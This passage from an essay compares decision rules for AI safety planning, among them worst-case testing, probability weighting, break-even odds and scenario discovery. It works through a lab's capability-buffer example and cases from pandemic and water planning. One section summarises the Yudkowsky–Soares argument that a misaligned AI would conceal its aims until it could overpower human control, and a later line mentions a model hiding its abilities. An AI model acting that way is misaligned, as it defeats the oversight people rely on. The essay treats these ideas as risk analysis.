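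The Covid-19 pandemic showed the weakness of this approach. The 2017 register included a severe scenario for pandemic influenza, but its scenario for other new infectious diseases had only several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the reliance on a single scenario for each risk. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects and neglected ways to stop it spreading. It recommended using a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how several risks might combine.

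The influenza scenario was severe enough, with hundreds of thousands of deaths, but it tested the wrong parts of the plan. British strategy treated the spread of pandemic influenza as more or less unstoppable, so the scenario barely tested contact tracing or quarantine. A plan can pass a test against the deadliest scenario on the list and still fail in a less deadly one that calls for different measures.

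The UK government still uses the reasonable worst case, including in the 2025 health assessment. According to its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the country also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. This gives some protection if the government chooses the wrong worst case.

### Worst-case arguments about AI

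Some of the firmest advocates of worst-case assumptions in AI work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, its staff members Collman, Rogero and Brewer begin by contrasting AI with ordinary engineering. Bridge builders know that a collapse may kill people but will not kill a billion, whereas developers of frontier AI don't know the limits of what they are working on. They can ask clever people to imagine dangers and turn the answers into a list of warning signs, but the list will be incomplete, perhaps fatally.

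Collman and his co-authors compare the situation to a minefield, where one has to avoid the mines one can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid those one cannot yet detect. They reviewed five safety plans from 2023 to 2025 and found that most dealt with the first task to some extent, but the third was largely absent. OpenAI, for instance, promised to test against the worst case "we know of". They think this is inadequate for a system under strong pressure to find gaps, and write that for superintelligence "'we address almost all catastrophic threats' is a loss condition". As in computer security, a defence that covers 99 percent of the possible attacks may almost always fail, because the attacker uses the remaining 1 percent.

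Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of the total risk and of the chance that they have missed a dangerous capability, even if the numbers are guesses, so this argument should not be read as a plea for maximin. They also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Someone confident of that doesn't need a special rule for unknown odds, since they would choose to stop by ordinary probability weighting. The worst-case argument matters more for people who think this estimate of disaster is too high but can't say what the right one is.

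The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the case at greater length. Barrett and colleagues reconstruct the argument as four claims: current techniques can reach superintelligence, the resulting system will not share human aims, it will be able to overpower human control, and the first lethal failure will be final. The fourth claim contains most of the precautionary reasoning. A misaligned system would have reason to hide its aims until it could win, so people might get no usable warning and no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would ban any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence, partly because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it.

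Barrett and his co-authors doubt that anyone could dismiss all the serious objections to the argument, but they do not try to settle whether it is right. They also point out that its framing leaves out catastrophes caused by less advanced systems, for example when people use them maliciously. A plan built around superintelligence could suit those catastrophes as badly as Britain's influenza plans suited Covid-19.

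### Where the list stops

Any worst-case rule needs a list of scenarios that ends somewhere, and some fields have a physical reason for where to end it. Particle physicists could answer the worry that a new accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth by pointing out that cosmic rays with the same or higher energies already hit the planet all the time. AI developers have no similar argument, because no natural process already exposes the world to more capable AI models, and no known law limits how far a model's test score can jump.

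Suppose the example lab adds a scenario with a jump of 80 points. All three buffers fail, with losses of 21.5, 23 and 26 and regrets of 0, 1.5 and 4.5.

| Plan | Largest loss, four scenarios | Largest loss with the 80-point jump | Largest regret with the 80-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-point buffer | 21.5 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| 30-point buffer | 23 | 23 | 17 |
| 60-point buffer | 6 | 26 | 4.5 |

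Maximin now chooses the 15-point buffer, because every plan fails in the worst case and this one is the cheapest. The lab has become more pessimistic about capability jumps, yet following the rule would now cut its safety margin from 60 points to 15. The 60-point buffer still prevents the harm in all four of the original scenarios, but those scenarios no longer affect the choice.

A scenario that combines fast growth, slow installation and the 35-point jump also defeats every buffer, and adding it gives exactly the same losses as adding the 80-point jump. An analyst who noticed that the three difficulties could coincide, and added that scenario to the test, would therefore make the lab's plan worse.

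Simple repairs to maximin don't help here. Leximin compares the second-worst results when the worst are tied, but 21.5 is less than 26, so there is no tie to break. If the lab ignored the delay and counted only the harm when a plan fails, all three plans would tie at 20 and leximin would choose the 60-point buffer. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of each plan's best and worst results. The 15-point buffer does better than the 60-point buffer by 4.5 on both results, so it has the better average whatever the weights.

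### Limiting the list

The usual reply is to admit only plausible scenarios, as the British register does. This is sensible and probably unavoidable, because without some limit an analyst could defeat any plan by imagining a larger jump. But the choice of scenarios then depends on what "plausible" means, as does much of Anthropic's advice on "strongest plausible threat actors". If it means "not too unlikely", the lab is still relying on a probability, and it doesn't have to write that probability down.

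The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a more explicit version in 1982. The decision-maker rates how reliable each possible set of probabilities is, discards those below a chosen level, and works out every plan's average result under each remaining set. The best plan is the one whose lowest average is highest. If all the sets are equally reliable, including those that put all the weight on a single scenario, this is ordinary maximin. If only one set remains, it is ordinary probability weighting. Somebody still has to choose the level. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks people can always assign probabilities, and he finds all the rules that avoid them "terrible".

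Officials also tend to find a scenario more plausible after it has happened, which is too late if the harm can't be undone. For example, the 2026 edition of the British register added a mass IT outage like the one CrowdStrike caused in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

### Using regret

A second option is to keep the 80-point jump on the list and use minimax regret, which still chooses the 60-point buffer. When no plan can prevent the harm, the only regret is the money or time spent on the wider buffer. That regret is 4.5, much smaller than the 18.5 the 15-point plan could produce in the fast scenario. Under this rule, the decision depends mainly on scenarios where the choice of plan makes a difference, which seems right for a company deciding between safety plans.

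However, a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. In *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, Gray identifies minimax regret as the only one of eight rules that can change its ranking of two options when a third is added. This happens in the example if the lab also considers a 40-point buffer, which survives slow installation at a loss of 4. The largest regret for the 30-point plan rises from 17 to 19, while that of the 15-point plan stays at 18.5, so the two swap ranks even though neither plan has changed. The 60-point buffer still ranks first, but a lab that ruled it out as too slow might be uneasy about the ranking of the others.

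The list of scenarios matters again once a wider buffer is available. A 100-point buffer carries a loss of 10 in every scenario and is just enough to survive the 80-point jump, so both rules choose it. If a 120-point jump is added to the list, maximin goes back to choosing 15 points, while minimax regret still chooses 100. Minimax regret keeps the lab from overreacting to scenarios that no plan survives, but it doesn't determine how large a jump the lab should be able to survive.

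### Not building the system

Advocates of a halt would object that the lab has left out the option of not building the system. They argue that the lab should take this option if no plan survives a plausible scenario. If a flood would overtop every dam design, engineers would look for another site rather than choose the cheapest dam.

Suppose that not building means a loss of 15 in every scenario, and that the lab can choose only between this and the three original buffers. If the scenarios include the 80-point jump, a lab using maximin chooses not to build, because the smallest worst-case loss among the buffers is 21.5. A lab using minimax regret still chooses the 60-point buffer. The buffer's largest regret is now 11, in the 80-point jump, while not building has a regret of 13.5 if growth is steady.

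That disagreement depends on treating a failure as a loss of 20. If the failure could kill a large part of humanity, 20 is far too low beside a loss of 15 for not building. With a loss of 2,000, both rules favor not building. Much of the dispute about halting AI is therefore about how large the harm would be and whether to include a scenario that no plan survives, and relatively little is about the choice between Wald's rule and Savage's.

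### The cost of caution

Maximin counts the loss caused by caution, but only in the worst scenario. If each point of buffer adds 0.4 to the loss in the four original scenarios, instead of 0.1, the 60-point plan loses 24 in every scenario. The 15-point plan loses 6 under steady growth and 26 in the other three. Maximin still selects the 60-point plan, which loses 18 more than the 15-point plan under steady growth and only 2 less in the worst case. It would do so even if everyone at the lab agreed that steady growth was by far the most likely scenario. Minimax regret selects the 30-point buffer because it also counts excessive caution as a mistake.

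Caution can have drawbacks that are hard to see beforehand. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might spread until it replaced all the ordinary water on Earth. Scientists went on experimenting and soon found that polywater did not exist. If they had heeded the warning, they might never have found out. An AI developer that stops building models may similarly lose the chance to learn that a feared capability is harmless, or how to control it.

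Caution can also have a bad worst case. Barrett and colleagues write that a country that halts frontier AI might lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, as well as its position relative to countries that continue. Anthropic similarly argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. In the example, the lab loses 15 by not building only if nobody else builds the system. If a rival builds it without a safeguard and causes the same harm, the lab loses 35, which is more than it would lose under any of its own plans in any scenario, so maximin would then favor building.

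Yudkowsky and Soares answer this by saying that the halt must bind everyone. Their treaty obliges its members to prevent the development of superintelligence in their own territory and to help dissuade non-members from developing it. But Barrett and his co-authors observe that the book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. A worst-case test of the treaty would have to include a country that signs it and cheats.

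## Weighting scenarios by probability

Unlike maximin, probability weighting accounts for how likely each scenario is. A rare disaster still counts, but less than a more likely one of the same severity.

### The case for using odds

Safety teams have limited money and time, so working on one safeguard delays another. Suppose a team can remove either a one-in-ten chance of some harm or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm twice as bad. Removing the first risk prevents fifty times as much harm on average, but a team following a worst-case rule would work on the second.

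Defenders of weighting also argue that planners who claim not to use probabilities use them anyway. Leaving a scenario out of a test has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The British officials and Bureau of Reclamation staff who discarded scenarios they found implausible were judging what was likely, but an outsider would find it hard to challenge a judgement without a number.

A stated number can turn out to be wrong, and people can learn from the error. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove false than one containing a number. If analysts predict that AI will increase some kind of damage tenfold, and the next year's figures show no change, they know they have to revise their model. A number also exposes disagreements that a phrase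 such as Anthropic's "very low" can hide.

Regulators can also enforce a numerical limit. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The limit gives manufacturers and officials a clear standard, even when they dispute whether a design meets it.

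### Expected loss

The expected loss of a plan is the average of its losses across the scenarios, with each loss counted in proportion to its probability. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s*, and *L*(*a*, *s*) is again the loss from plan *a* in that scenario, then

*E*(*a*) = sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*)

and the rule is to choose the plan with the smallest *E*(*a*).

Suppose the example lab's staff assign probabilities of 70 percent to steady growth, 20 percent to fast growth, and 5 percent each to slow installation and the jump. The 30-point buffer loses 3 under steady or fast growth and 23 under the other two scenarios, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5. A more worried colleague might assign 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent instead.

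| Plan | Expected loss at 70, 20, 5 and 5% | Expected loss at 60, 20, 10 and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15-point buffer | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 30-point buffer | 5 | 7 |
| 60-point buffer | 6 | 6 |

The 30-point buffer is the better choice under the first set of odds, and the 60-point buffer is better under the second. The two sets are similar, and the staff would struggle to show that either was wrong.

The 60-point buffer costs 3 more than the 30-point buffer in every scenario, but it saves 20 in the two scenarios where the smaller buffer fails, slow installation and the jump. It is therefore the better choice if those two scenarios have a combined probability above 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent. How the remaining probability divides between steady and fast growth does not affect this comparison.

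Weighting handles two cases that maximin handled poorly. When the lab added a jump of 80 points, which none of the three buffers survives, maximin switched to the smallest buffer. Under weighting, that scenario adds the same loss to every plan, so the threshold between the 30-point and 60-point buffers stays at 15 percent. In the second case, each point of buffer added 0.4 to the loss instead of 0.1, and maximin still selected the 60-point buffer. At the first set of odds, the expected losses for the 15-point, 30-point and 60-point buffers are 12, 14 and 24, so weighting selects the 15-point buffer.

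The choice of buffer depends on how bad a failure is. If a failure means a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 15 percent to 0.15 percent, and the 60-point buffer is clearly better with either set of odds. Worst-case testing and probability weighting will often lead to the same plan when the harm is enormous and the precaution requires fairly few resources. They are more likely to lead to different plans when the precaution requires many resources and the failure is serious but survivable.

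The calculation also assumes that the four scenarios cover everything that could happen, since their probabilities add up to 100 percent. Fast growth, slow installation and a jump would together defeat all three buffers, but a lab that never listed this combination has in effect given it a probability of zero. This is a common problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

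### Risk-based water planning

Some water companies apply this reasoning by holding the yearly chance of a shortage below a set level. Borgomeo, Hall and colleagues tested the method on London's water supply in *Risk-based water resources planning* (2014). They started from official British climate projections, which attach probabilities to a wide range of changes in temperature and rainfall. They used a weather generator to turn these projections into many long sequences of artificial but realistic weather. They then ran the sequences through a model of the supply system and recorded how often London would have to restrict water use.

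The water company had already decided how often it was willing to impose restrictions of each severity. The researchers could therefore calculate the probability that it would have to impose them more often than planned. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, this probability rose to as much as 50 percent by 2040. They could also compare the cost of different ways to reduce it, and found that London might need both new supplies and lower demand.

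England has since adopted a standard of this kind. In 2020 the Environment Agency asked water companies to plan so that, by about 2040, the chance of needing emergency measures such as standpipes in the street would be no more than 1 in 500 in any year. At that limit, the chance over fifty years is still nearly 10 percent. Customers may think that risk is too high, or that reducing it costs too much, but they can see what level of protection they are paying for.

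Nobody has measured an English river's flow for 500 years, so planners have to estimate the figure from simulations. If the simulated weather contains too few long droughts, the calculated risk will be too low, and the company may meet its target on paper without being safe. The Bureau of Reclamation had a similar problem with its earlier projections for the Colorado River. Partly for this reason, some planners use decision scaling, which leaves probabilities until last.

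### From hazard to harm

AI developers have no equivalent of London's supply model, so some researchers are trying to calculate risk step by step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two parts. Analysts first map how a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, could lead to harm. They set out the event that starts the sequence, everything that must happen next, and the safeguards that could interrupt it. They then estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would result.

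Analysts seldom have enough data for the second part, so they ask experts for a best guess and a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value for each step from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

Touzet and colleagues warn against treating the steps or the attempts as independent when they are not. Someone whose first hundred phishing attacks fail will probably learn from them, so the next attack may have a better chance. An analyst who assigns every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the risk that one eventually succeeds. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to trust numbers too much, especially when they look precise.

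Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of these concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers in this model are groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a public web application. They also steal data and threaten to publish it. The yearly damage is

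groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimated each quantity assuming that AI gives attackers no useful help. To estimate the number of groups, they started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware suppliers and assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size. They assumed that 40 percent of these groups targeted companies of this size, that 40 percent of those that did used both kinds of extortion, and that 29 percent of those using both got in through a software flaw. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

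Three rough calculations of how many attacks a group attempts each year gave 150 based on its working time, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it would need to stay motivated. The central estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500. With about 10 percent of attempts succeeding, 10 groups would carry out about 200 successful attacks a year (10 × 200 × 0.1). About 30 percent of successful attacks lead to a payment, and these groups seek about $100,000 on average. Ransoms would therefore total about $6 million a year, not counting lost business or repairs.

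The inputs are not fully independent. The researchers derived the estimates of 350 and 400 attempts partly from the assumed 10 percent chance of success, so an error in that assumption would affect two of the four quantities. The uncertainty also compounds because the inputs are multiplied. With the chance of success held at 10 percent, the lower ends of the other two ranges give about 8 successful attacks a year and the upper ends give 2,000.

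The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step, because the model assumes that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. The attackers have to get in, run their software, gain wider access, find valuable data and so on. If there are ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If AI raises the chance for each step to 90 percent, the attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time. A modest error in the estimate for each step can therefore produce a large error in the estimate for the whole attack.

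To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave a second set. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers also had a language model play five different experts.

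The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, and in some places the difference was more than tenfold. The researchers used only simulated experts to estimate the increases in the other eight models, so those totals may well be too low.

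For the human experts, the average total also lay above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results, which means a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. An expected loss may therefore depend mostly on the extreme values, which experts find hardest to judge. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and for finding the steps where a defence would help most.

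That assessment seems fair. Someone who disagrees with the ransomware model can assume 30 such groups instead of 10 and see how much the total changes. A company could not yet use the total to decide whether to release an AI model.

### The record of AI forecasts

Experts' estimates deserve more trust if their earlier ones were accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

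Some of the errors were large. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, that its AI agents had found.

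Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most of them, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for two tests of programming and AI research were also fairly close. The clearest failure was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Murray and colleagues used Cybench as one of their two tests for estimating the risk of cyberattacks.

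Many of these mistakes went in the same direction, so averaging more forecasters would not have removed them. A lab that relied on those forecasts would probably have given too much weight to steady growth. In the example, the choice of buffer changes if the combined probability of a jump and slow installation rises from 10 to 20 percent.

A lab also cannot correct for this by assuming that progress will always be faster than forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75 percent.

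The same group has since changed its forecasts quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods had improved.

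Less than three months later, they and their co-authors made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

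METR's figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the August forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. Defenders of forecasting could also argue that the process worked, because the group behind the forecast published its odds, noticed that they fitted the new evidence badly, and corrected them. But work on a safeguard that takes a year to build may need to start before the forecast is corrected.

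### Estimates of catastrophe

Forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely, and they can't check them within a year or two, as they can a predicted test score. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer together.

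In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent, although this narrower set of events should be no more likely. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

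The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to support such an estimate. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction, and there is no agreement on what would count as a similar case. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they think amounts to a feeling expressed as a number.

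They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill with very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated rare disasters a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better, but not by much. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37 percent chance of that outcome, and the second's imply a 90 percent chance. A hundred questions therefore leave reasonable doubt about which forecaster to trust, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

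They argue in part that officials who want to restrict what people may do owe those people reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's intuition about extinction is a poor reason. This objection has less force against a company that uses rough odds to decide where to assign its own engineers.

An obvious reply is that a government still has to judge the risk even if it refuses to give a probability. If it does nothing, it is treating the risk as too small to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they do not want governments to ignore the risk. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But this standard would rule out most burdensome restrictions on AI development, so people who think the risk is 10 percent will not regard it as neutral.

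Murray and colleagues would reply that breaking a risk into steps makes the estimate rely less on intuition. This is persuasive for ransomware, where many of the steps have been familiar for years. But they say their method does not cover entirely new kinds of attack made possible by AI. When the steps are unfamiliar, an expert may just be guessing at each one instead of guessing once at the whole risk.

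Better forecasters could also help. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions. It is still unclear how well they do on other types, including conditional questions about how one event would affect the chances of another. The lab's question, how much a wider buffer would reduce the chance of harm, is conditional. Forecasting systems may be good at such questions, but someone would have to show this on questions with checkable answers.

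### Which numbers have a record

Planners should not apply the argument about extinction to every other probability. Researchers have over a decade of data on the computing power used to train AI models, and its growth has been fairly steady. A company also knows how many chips it has ordered. Forecasts of test scores are less reliable, but there are enough of them to estimate their usual error. If scores have often come out 20 points above the median forecast, a lab can widen its range accordingly.

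Attempted misuse also leaves a record. One study that Murray and colleagues describe drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The record is patchy because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often do not report attacks. Sources also count different things. A widely quoted figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean more than 160,000 that year for each person the researchers assumed was involved. They found this implausible and suspected that some sources were counting every phishing email or automated scan. Such data may still show whether attacks are rising, if the same organisation counts them in the same way each year.

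No mass-casualty attack with help from AI is on record. This is some evidence against a high yearly risk, which would probably have led to an attack by now. But thirty years without an event are statistically compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 10 percent, and most of those years passed before AI could have helped anyone. Planners have even less evidence for estimating the chance that a future model hides its abilities, or that a safeguard withstands an attacker with a much better model than today's.

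An expected loss may combine a well-measured growth rate, a rough count of attackers and a pure guess about whether a safeguard holds. The total is no more reliable than the guess, but multiplying the numbers together hides this. A developer that publishes such a total should therefore also publish the inputs and say which ones rest on data.

### Ranges and break-even odds

Defenders of weighting can accept much of this criticism and replace exact probabilities with, for example, broad bands. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others with nine levels of likelihood, each covering a range of odds. The bands suit rare events with little data, because an expert may be able to say that the odds of an event are nearer to one in a hundred than one in ten thousand, but not be more precise.

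For the example lab, a range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose a buffer. If the staff agree that slow installation and the jump together have a probability between 2 and 12 percent, the 30-point buffer is better throughout the range. If they agree on 20 to 50 percent, the 60-point buffer is better. They need a further rule only if the range includes 15 percent. If it runs from 5 to 40 percent, for example, the 30-point buffer has an expected loss of between 4 and 11, while the 60-point buffer always loses 6. Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend choosing the option with the lowest maximum expected loss, which here is the 60-point buffer.

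The other option is to start with the decision and calculate the break-even odds, the probability at which a precaution is just worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ (harm × share of the risk it removes)

The 15 percent threshold is specific to this example, in which the extra buffer costs 3, the harm is 20, and the buffer removes all of the risk in the two scenarios that matter. If it removed only half, the break-even probability would be 30 percent. The staff now only have to agree on whether those scenarios are more likely than the break-even probability.

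A break-even probability can show whether a disagreement matters. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent extinction by AI, and that extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as the precaution's drawbacks. The break-even probability is then 0.1 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.38 percent and the AI experts put it at 3 percent, so both groups should want the precaution despite their eightfold disagreement. If extinction were only 100 times as bad as the drawbacks, the break-even probability would be 1 percent, and only the AI experts should want the precaution.

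Using break-even odds shifts part of the argument from probability to value, which may be no easier to settle. If extinction is millions of times worse than a delay, as many people would say, the break-even probability is so small that almost any expensive precaution seems justified, and opponents can reasonably ask how anyone knows the risk exceeds one in a million. The method is more useful for choices like the lab's, where the threshold is 15 percent and engineers have some experience of how often installation runs late.

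## Searching for the conditions that break a plan

A lab can work out break-even odds only for scenarios that somebody has thought of. The staff in the example thought of four and missed the combination of fast growth, slow installation and a jump, under which even the 60-point buffer fails. Analysts use vulnerability discovery to find such combinations before asking how likely they are.

### Agreeing on where a plan fails

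Suppose one engineer at the lab gives a 35-point jump a 1 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent. They will disagree about the expected loss of a 30-point buffer, but they can agree that it would fail if the jump came with fast growth and a four-month installation. The lab would then need 5 × 4 + 35 = 55 points.

The failure also shows what to fix. In the slow-installation scenario, the lab needs 40 points because the engineers take eight months, so a quicker installation would help. In the jump scenario, a quicker installation would not be enough, because 35 of the 55 points come from the jump itself. No one could have worked this out from the plan's expected loss of 5 alone.

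The same reasoning has helped on the Colorado River, where seven states have long argued over how much water to expect. For a study published in 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation and RAND combined many possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation to make 23,508 futures. They found that supplies to Arizona, California and Nevada were vulnerable if the long-term flow at Lee Ferry averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the river had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions, so an official who distrusted the climate projections had no reason to reject the finding.

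The states could agree on this partly because they accept the same simulation of the river. People also have to agree on what counts as failure. For those three states, the analysts set the threshold at an elevation of 1,000 feet in Lake Mead, and a different threshold would have produced a different set of failures.

### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed the best-known method of this kind, Robust Decision Making, in the early 2000s. It has five steps.

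1. Analysts and decision-makers choose a plan to test, usually the current one. They list what they are unsure about, agree on a model that links the plan to its results, and decide how bad a result has to be to count as a failure.
2. A computer runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain conditions.
3. The analysts look for what the failing cases have in common.
4. They revise the plan. A hedging action improves its results under the conditions that defeat it, while a shaping action makes those conditions less likely.
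5. They compare the revised plans with the original, including what each one costs and where it still fails. The decision-makers then choose a plan or ask for another round.

Nobody has to state a probability until the last step. Decision-makers may well disagree then about whether an expensive fix is worth having, but their disagreement will be about a few specific conditions rather than the future in general.

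The number of runs depends on the problem and the model's speed. Miro (2022), in *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley*, tested a Californian water district's plans against 1,872 futures. Analysts ran many thousands of futures for the much larger Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, according to *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*. They varied factors including demand, climate, the yield of local sources and the difficulty of carrying out projects.

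Eight uncertain factors with five possible values each already make 390,625 combinations, more than even thousands of runs can cover. Analysts therefore test a sample, often chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into equal slices and draws from every slice. They can also sample in stages, putting later runs where the early results change most sharply, which helps them find where the plan starts to fail.

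When a plan has several goals, a single score can hide a failure in one of them. Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery*, a page in an online guide to planning methods, notes that analysts have dealt with this by searching for failures on each measure separately. A safety plan might need one search for conditions where it fails to prevent harm and another for conditions where it causes delays the company would find intolerable.

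### Finding what the failures have in common

The 30-point buffer fails wherever

growth per month × months to install + jump > 30

For a small search, the lab could test growth of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points a month, installation times of 2, 4, 6 and 8 months, and jumps of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. The plan fails in 58 of the 100 combinations.

A list of 58 failures is not much use to a busy executive, so analysts use scenario discovery to reduce it to a short description. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes scenario discovery as a quantitative method that defines scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Analysts thus get the scenario from the test, whereas in worst-case testing and probability weighting they have to supply it at the start.

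Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The algorithm looks for a "box", which is a set of limits such as "jump of at least 20 points and installation of at least 4 months". Two measures show how well a box describes the failures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

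A box with low coverage misses many of the ways the plan can fail, and one with low density includes many cases where the plan works, which would cause needless alarm.

PRIM starts with a box around all the cases and peels it. At each step it can cut a thin slice off the low or high end of any one factor, so with *p* factors there are 2*p* possible cuts. It makes the cut that leaves the highest density, then repeats the process on the smaller box.

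The lab has three factors, so there are six possible first cuts. Removing the cases with no jump leaves 56 failures in 80 cases, a density of 70 percent. Removing the two-month installations leaves 48 in 75, or 64 percent, and removing the slowest growth leaves 50 in 80, or 62.5 percent. Cuts at the high ends would remove mostly failures. PRIM therefore removes the cases with no jump, and its next two cuts are also on the jump.

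| Box | Cases inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 58 | 100% | 58% |
| Jump of 10 or more | 80 | 56 | 97% | 70% |
| Jump of 20 or more | 60 | 51 | 88% | 85% |
| Jump of 30 or more | 40 | 40 | 69% | 100% |

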